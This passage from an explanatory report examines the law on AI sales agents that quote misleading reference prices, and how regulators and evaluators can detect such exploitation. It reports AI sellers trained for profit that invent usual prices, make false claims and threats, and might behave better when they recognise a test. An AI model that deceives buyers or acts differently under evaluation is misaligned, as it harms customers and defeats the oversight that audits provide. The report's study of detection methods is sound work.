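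A true price that the seller picked for its effect can also be misleading, depending on how the agent describes it. Suppose three similar cameras sold last month for $380, $410 and $560, and the agent mentions only the $560. If it calls that the going rate, the omission probably makes the statement misleading. If it says "one like this sold for $560 last month", the statement is true, and a regulator would have to show that the average consumer took that one sale as the going rate. A staged concession, such as a drop from $620 to $480, is similarly hard to challenge unless the agent says it is making a special exception.

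A shop whose pricing algorithm sets a price of $63.94 for weeks and then lowers it to $46.30 can obey the FTC's Guides and the EU's 30-day rule, and still earn money from people who buy only because the price used to be higher. If the algorithm uses no data about individuals, the personalised-pricing laws don't apply either.

Lawmakers have good reason not to ban some of these tactics. A ban on high opening offers would need an official definition of a reasonable price, and regulators are unlikely to know what a used camera is worth better than the people bargaining over it. The case for leaving the law as it stands is weakest when a seller bases its opening offer on a profile of one buyer's biases. In the EU and much of the United States, this might be legal if the shop disclosed that it used personal data.

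### When nobody told the agent to do it

Suppose a camera shop instructs its agent only to maximise profit, and after a month of training the agent is telling buyers that the camera usually goes for $700. The shop can't escape consumer law by saying it never asked for this, because the FTC doesn't have to prove intent in a deception case. It has to show that the claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them.

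European law is equally strict. CHS Tour Services sued a competitor, the Austrian travel agency Team4 Travel, for advertising exclusive rights to certain hotels. Team4 believed the claim because the hotels had promised exclusivity in their contracts, but the hotels had also let rooms to CHS. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that a misleading claim is unfair even if the trader took all the care that could be expected. Two years later, in a case about the cable company UPC, it held that wrong information given to a single customer by mistake can be an unfair practice. An AI seller could therefore break the law by inventing a price in a single chat.

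Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. In 2024, the airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. In California, a statute that took effect in January 2026 bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

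Intent matters more for fraud, where the buyer usually has to prove that the seller knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. An owner who never reads the agent's messages may not know that it made a false statement, but after a few complaints about the $700, that ignorance would start to look reckless.

Article 5 of the AI Act covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, and the Act's preamble says that no one need have intended significant harm. But the techniques must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive. The Commission's guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. They are more lenient when the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken proper steps to prevent it. A shop that trained an agent only to maximise profit and never tested what it said would struggle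 to claim that leniency.

The buyer would normally make a claim against the shop, which made the sale and kept the money. The shop might then try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the model, and the outcome would depend on their contract and on which of them trained the model. The shop has a fair complaint if the supplier's model invents prices despite an instruction to be truthful, but a much weaker one if the model began inventing them only after the shop trained it to increase profit.

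## How can regulators and evaluators detect exploitation?

It is illegal for a shop to invent a "usual price", but a buyer looking at a crossed-out $700 can't tell whether anyone ever paid it. Groups of shoppers can compare the prices they see. Evaluators with access to a sales agent can run experiments on it, and regulators can order a company to hand over its records.

### One box of crackers, three "original" prices

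In September 2025, Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank, organised an audit of prices on Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, with Consumer Reports and the journalism group More Perfect Union. They published it that December as *Same Cart, Different Price*. The audit had 437 volunteers, split into five group sessions. Everyone in a session looked for the same 18 to 20 items at the same Safeway or Target store at the same time, took screenshots of the prices and left without buying. Many submitted incomplete screenshots or chose the wrong product, size or store, which left 193 usable records.

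In the audit, 74% of the items had more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. When prices for an item varied, the highest was 13% above the lowest on average. Basket totals varied by about 7%, which Groundwork Collaborative estimates could amount to $1,200 a year for a household of four. That estimate assumes that the household pays the whole difference every week. The volunteers filled their baskets only once, so the audit can't show whether the same people keep getting the high prices.

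In the most relevant finding, every volunteer at a Seattle Safeway saw a box of saltine crackers for $3.99, but some saw a crossed-out "original" price of $5.93 and others saw $5.99 or $6.69. A bottle of ketchup at a Washington Safeway similarly cost everyone $4.99 but had four different original prices. In both cases, only the original price differed between shoppers. Ngwe estimated how much raising the original price helps sales at clothing outlets, relative to cutting the actual price. If that ratio held for crackers, raising the original price from $5.93 to $6.69 would help sales about as much as a price cut of 13 to 15 cents.

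In *Same Cart Different Price*, a presentation of the audit to a United Nations working group, Gardner and Gedye (2026) call this "fictitious pricing". They may be right, but a more innocent explanation is that Instacart was testing three regular prices on three groups of shoppers when Safeway put the crackers on sale for everyone. In that case, each shopper saw a price that the store had really been asking their group to pay. Someone who took $6.69 for the store's usual price would still have been mistaken.

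Instacart told the auditors that it assigned customers to its tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. The audit partly supports this. The auditors compared the prices seen by shoppers of different ages, races, genders and incomes, and by frequent and infrequent Instacart users, and found no meaningful differences. However, they hadn't collected the Safeway volunteers' shopping histories, so they couldn't include everyone in the full analysis. They also compared only selling prices, so they didn't check which kinds of shoppers saw the $6.69.

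Instacart also said that most customers saw the standard price. Gardner and Gedye reply that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price, but that figure comes from one store, the Seattle Safeway, and it is consistent with Instacart's claim. At that store, 62% of shoppers saw the highest of four prices for a box of Wheat Thins. If that was the standard price, most shoppers saw it and the rest got a discount.

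On 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the audit came out, Instacart ended all item price tests. It had offered the tests to retailers since 2023, and it declined to tell AP how many customers they had affected. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, shops and food brands can still use the platform to test promotions and discounts. Two shoppers should therefore see the same price for the crackers but might be offered different discounts.

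### What the shoppers could not see

Instacart assured retailers on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". It also advertised that its pricing software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3%. The volunteers saw prices but not purchases, so they couldn't check this claim or find out whether crackers sold better at $6.69 than at $5.93. They also couldn't tell how long the store had charged either price, or how it was chosen for each shopper. Gardner and Gedye point out that patents held by Instacart and its pricing subsidiary describe grouping customers by purchase history, age and income. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open. Because a patent is only evidence of what a company has considered doing, regulators would need the company's records to establish what it did.

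Officials have since asked for some of those records. New York's attorney general wrote to Instacart in January 2026 about its agreements with 14 retailers and brands, and the chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to the company in March. The FTC's October orders require Instacart and eight other companies to document the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices. Their answers are due 45 days after they receive the order, around mid-December. The orders are part of a market study and don't accuse any of the nine of breaking the law, as James (2026) explains in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*.

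James also notes that a price difference alone doesn't establish that a company used someone's personal data. An auditor can test for that with pairs of shoppers who differ in only one respect. At the camera shop, one shopper's account might show a history of paying the first price offered, and the other's a history of haggling. Both shoppers ask for the same camera in the same minute. If the shoppers with no history of haggling pay $40 more on average over many such pairs, the difference in history is the likely reason.

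The auditor also needs some pairs of accounts with identical histories, to measure how much prices can differ by chance. A shop that varies its prices at random will show different prices even to identical shoppers, and a sales agent may do the same because a language model's output is usually partly random. The main drawback of this method is that somebody has to spend months haggling to give an account a convincing history.

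### A controlled test of a sales agent

An evaluator who can run the agent privately has much more control. Suppose every negotiation is over the same used camera, which the shop bought for $300. Similar cameras have sold for about $430. The agent gets the same instructions each time and accurate records of the shop's costs, demand for the camera and past sales. A simple program plays the buyer, with a $500 limit and a fixed rule for counteroffers.

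The evaluator then varies only the anchor, the usual price that the buyer mentions early in the negotiation. In half of the negotiations, the buyer says these cameras usually go for $450, and in the other half, $550. The evaluator measures the price pass-through, which is the change in the final price for each extra dollar in the anchor. If the average final price is $430 with the lower anchor and $455 with the higher one, the pass-through is $25 divided by $100, or 25 cents per dollar.

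The buyer follows the same rule in both halves, so the extra $25 must come from how the seller responds to the buyer's mistaken belief. The transcripts show whether the seller just held out longer or told the buyer that $550 was typical, which its own records contradict.

This version tests the seller. To test buyers, the evaluator can run the experiment described earlier, in which people spend real money and the agent opens at either $480 or $620. If the evaluator assigns the opening price at random, it carries no information about what the product is worth, so any pass-through comes from buyers reacting to the number itself.

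The evaluator should set only that first number and leave the agent's instructions unchanged, because an instruction to open high, like the one Takenami and colleagues used, may make the agent bargain harder throughout the negotiation.

The evaluator should also report the share of negotiations that end in a sale. If an opening price of $620 drives away the toughest hagglers, the average price among the remaining buyers goes up, even if none of them pays more.

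### How many negotiations are enough?

Haggling produces widely varying prices, so a handful of negotiations can't show much. The number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

where *s* is the standard deviation of the final prices and *d* is the difference the evaluator wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If final prices have a standard deviation of $50 and the evaluator wants to detect a $10 difference, *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 2,500 / 100, or 392 negotiations per group. If only 80% of negotiations end in a sale, the evaluator needs 490 per group to get 392 prices.

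The test needs far fewer negotiations when the gap between the anchors is wider. Oh and colleagues used opening prices of $520 and $550. With a pass-through of 25 cents per dollar, that $30 gap changes the final price by $7.50, and detecting the change takes about 700 negotiations per group. Opening prices of $480 and $620 would change the final price by $35, which would take 32 negotiations per group to detect. But the evaluator can't widen the gap indefinitely, because extreme prices make more people walk out.

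Testing whether an anchor works better on one kind of buyer than another takes more data. The evaluator needs four groups, with high and low anchors for each kind of buyer, and has to compare two differences that are both uncertain. Detecting a $10 gap between the anchor's effects on the two kinds of buyer takes 784 negotiations per group, or 3,136 in total, which would be expensive for an outside evaluator who has to pay people to haggle.

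Rare lies are also easy to miss. If an agent makes no false claims in 392 conversations, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that it does so in fewer than about one in 130. At that rate, an agent with a million customers would lie to more than 7,000 of them. All of these calculations apply to only one camera and one set of instructions, so an evaluator who wants a general result has to repeat the test with other goods and wording.

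### Checking what the seller said

An honest seller's opening price can influence buyers too, so a positive pass-through doesn't show that the agent lied. To determine whether it lied, the evaluator has to check each of the agent's claims about costs, demand and past prices against the records.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, built a system to check the emails that language models sent one another while running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. For each email, a language model listed the checkable claims, and ordinary code compared them with the simulator's log of events. The researchers examined 2,583 emails from 13 models that had instructions to run a profitable business but none about honesty. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned because they contained a false claim, manipulation,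 a threat or an attempt to fix prices. False factual claims accounted for about 65% of the misaligned emails.

Finding the claims was harder than checking them. Li and colleagues repeated the process with models from two other companies and recorded 472 disagreements about which emails to flag. In 339 of these, one model had missed a claim that another had listed. The code reached different verdicts on comparable claims in only two cases. An evaluator who uses such a system will probably undercount false claims.

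A false claim also isn't necessarily a lie. The simulated traders made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their bank records. In 73% of those cases, the trader had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. Li and colleagues looked for signs of intent to deceive in summaries of the models' reasoning. Their main analysis confirmed no intent in the 131 false-claim emails that had a summary, but the summaries leave out much of the reasoning. Consumer law often doesn't require proof of intent, so the lack of it matters less here.

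Evaluators can't check every claim against sales records. In *EvoEmo* (2025), researchers optimised sellers to use emotion for profit. These sellers made false claims about a product's condition and about demand for it. They also made threats, for example to raise the price if the buyer didn't commit within five rounds. An evaluator can test that threat by having the buyer stall for six rounds and seeing whether the price goes up.

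Evaluators can learn more by recording different kinds of misconduct separately. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) includes a checklist for agents that push customers towards store credit instead of a refund. It has separate yes-or-no entries for making a false claim, using pressure or urgency, and persisting after the customer objects. These entries would distinguish a seller that nags but tells the truth from one that lies politely, which a single score for honesty or manipulation might not do.

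The evaluator can find out how much the shop earns from false claims by repeating the negotiations with a seller that may make only true statements. A program would check each message before the buyer sees it, much as the filter on Javo checks prices, discounts and policy statements. If the unrestricted seller gets $455 for the camera and the truthful one gets $440, the shop earns about $15 more per sale from the false claims. Tannenbaum put the same filter on both of the AI agents in the Javo trial, so the trial can't provide this comparison. The truthful seller may still mislead buyers by mentioning only the highest of several past prices, so the evaluator might require it to give the whole range.

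Evaluators can also compare a seller that sends messages with one that sends only numbers. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models negotiate over cheap groceries such as rice and soap, with and without messages. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a seller. Training raised its prices by 35% of the surplus with one method and 47% with a second. With the second method, the average price was above the buyer's limit. Another model, GPT-5.2, rated the seller's honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, and training lowered this rating by up to 0.72 points.

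The trained seller's prices stayed high when it couldn't send messages, which suggests that it didn't need to lie to get them. In one version of the test, though, it closed only 2.5% of deals without messages, compared with 63% with them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that the seller relied on aggressive offers. They also print an example in which a model trained to play both roles made offers past the other side's limit. An evaluator who read only its messages would have missed this change, because they were nearly the same bland pleasantries that the untrained model wrote.

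### What a company's records add

Regulators can get information that shoppers and outside evaluators cannot. In 2024 the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* required companies that supply pricing tools to list their data sources and every data field their software used, explain how the software determined prices, and provide its design and testing documents. The companies also had to describe changes to the software over time and submit any studies of how the tools affected prices, sales or revenue. Those studies could be especially valuable, because a company that has tested prices on millions of people may already have measured what an auditor wants to know.

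The FTC wrote that order for software that sorts customers or sets prices using data about them. It doesn't explicitly require a sales agent's prompts, its conversations or the reward used to train it, all of which an investigator would need along with the price history.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Price history | Whether the shop ever charged $700, and for how long | Whether it chose that price to make a later one look good |
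| Prompts | Whether the owner asked for a tactic | What the agent does without being asked |
| Reward definition | Whether training penalised false claims or lost customers | What the agent actually learned |
| Conversation logs | What the agent told each buyer and what it knew about them | What the buyer would have paid otherwise |

For the saltine crackers, a price history for each group of shoppers would show whether the store had really asked $6.69.

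An investigator who has both the logs and the agent can also replay conversations. Suppose the agent opened at $620 with a buyer whose file notes that they conceded quickly in March. The investigator runs the start of the conversation 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If the agent usually opens at $620 with the note and at $480 without it, the agent is basing its anchor on the buyer's past behaviour. Replays therefore give direct evidence of the tactic that is hardest to detect from outside, where each buyer sees only one opening price.

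Replaying a conversation requires the version of the agent that the buyer talked to. Tannenbaum froze Javo a week before the trial began, but a shop that keeps retraining its agent may no longer have the version a customer complains about. A regulator could require shops to keep old versions for as long as they keep the logs.

### Do existing benchmarks test pricing?

Several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, cover manipulation, but few involve prices. *DarkBench* (2025) tests for dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users. Its 660 prompts fall into six categories, including brand bias, flattery and attempts to keep people chatting, and none of the categories is pricing. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), *DarkBench* found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models.

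The manipulation tests by Akbulut and colleagues gave different results across public policy, finance and health, and across countries, so a model that does well on them could still manipulate people when it haggles. Using more manipulative tactics didn't reliably make their model more persuasive, so counting those tactics in transcripts can't measure how much money buyers lose.

Other benchmarks put the AI on the buyer's side. *SusBench* (2025) tests whether agents that operate a computer fall for dark patterns. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) includes a trick called price drift, in which the total at checkout doesn't quite match the prices of the items. Both are useful to someone choosing a shopping agent, but neither tests how an AI seller behaves.

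Benchmarks for sales agents may reward deception. Tannenbaum describes one, SalesLLM, which combines a score for progress towards a sale with a score for the customer's apparent intention to buy. A convincing lie about the usual price could raise both scores.

Three research projects each cover a different part of the problem. AgoraBench, the negotiation benchmark by Oh and colleagues, varies the opening price and measures the outcome of the deal, but doesn't check whether the seller's statements are true. Miceli-Barone and colleagues rate the seller's honesty, but only about its own price limit. Li and colleagues check factual claims against records, but their rules treat any price a seller sets independently as ordinary competition, so they would never flag an extreme opening offer. A benchmark for exploitation could combine the three by varying the opening price, checking claims about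 costs and past prices, and measuring the effect on what buyers pay.

### How a test can mislead

Testing an AI seller on simulated buyers is cheaper than testing it on people, but simulated buyers don't behave like people. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 80,000 experiments in which 17 AI shopping agents chose between products as prices, ratings and persuasive cues, such as claims of scarcity, were varied. These changes strongly affected the agents' choices and had far less effect on people's. If the same is true of haggling, a test with AI buyers will overstate how much an anchor raises the price a human buyer pays.

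A seller's score also depends on which simulated buyer it faces. On SalesLLM's English test, the scores that models earned with one simulated customer had a correlation of only 0.24 with the scores they earned with another, so a model that did very well with one could be mediocre with the other. Oh and colleagues also describe simulated buyers, especially those played by smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini, that made an offer and then made lower ones, which few people would do if they wanted the item.

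Evaluators can still use simulated buyers to search for suspicious behaviour, then repeat the most important comparisons with people. Checking a seller's claims against records depends less on whether simulated buyers react like people than measuring pass-through does, because a false claim about past prices is false whoever reads it. But a seller may make that claim only in response to something the buyer says, so the simulated buyers need to ask the questions real customers ask.

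A sales agent might also behave better during a test than it does with customers. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. A shop could do something similar on purpose, but a language model might also recognise a test without anyone planning it. A test buyer who always asks for the same camera, writes in perfect sentences and never pays would be fairly easy to recognise.

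Evaluators can make an AI seller less likely to recognize a test by copying the wording of real customers and by mixing undercover purchases with ordinary ones. They can also compare the test results with the shop's logs. If the agent invents a usual price in 3% of real conversations and in none of the test ones, the test has missed this behavior, whatever the reason. A regulator can't make this comparison if it sees only the company's own test results and not the logs.

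A high price isn't evidence of exploitation by itself. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When only the seller knew both sides' limits, sellers were rated just 1.0 to 1.3 out of 4 for honesty, yet they took only 28% to 42% of the surplus. When only the buyer knew both limits, sellers took 62% to 68%. The uninformed side usually opened with a demand beyond the other's real limit, and it still finished ahead after conceding a lot. An investigator who looked only for high prices would have flagged the sellers who knew less and missed the ones that misled buyers.

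An ordinary price doesn't prove that a seller was honest either. If the invented $700 figure leads a buyer with a $400 limit to pay $430, the sales figures will look normal because similar cameras have sold for about that much. The only evidence of the false claim is in the transcript.
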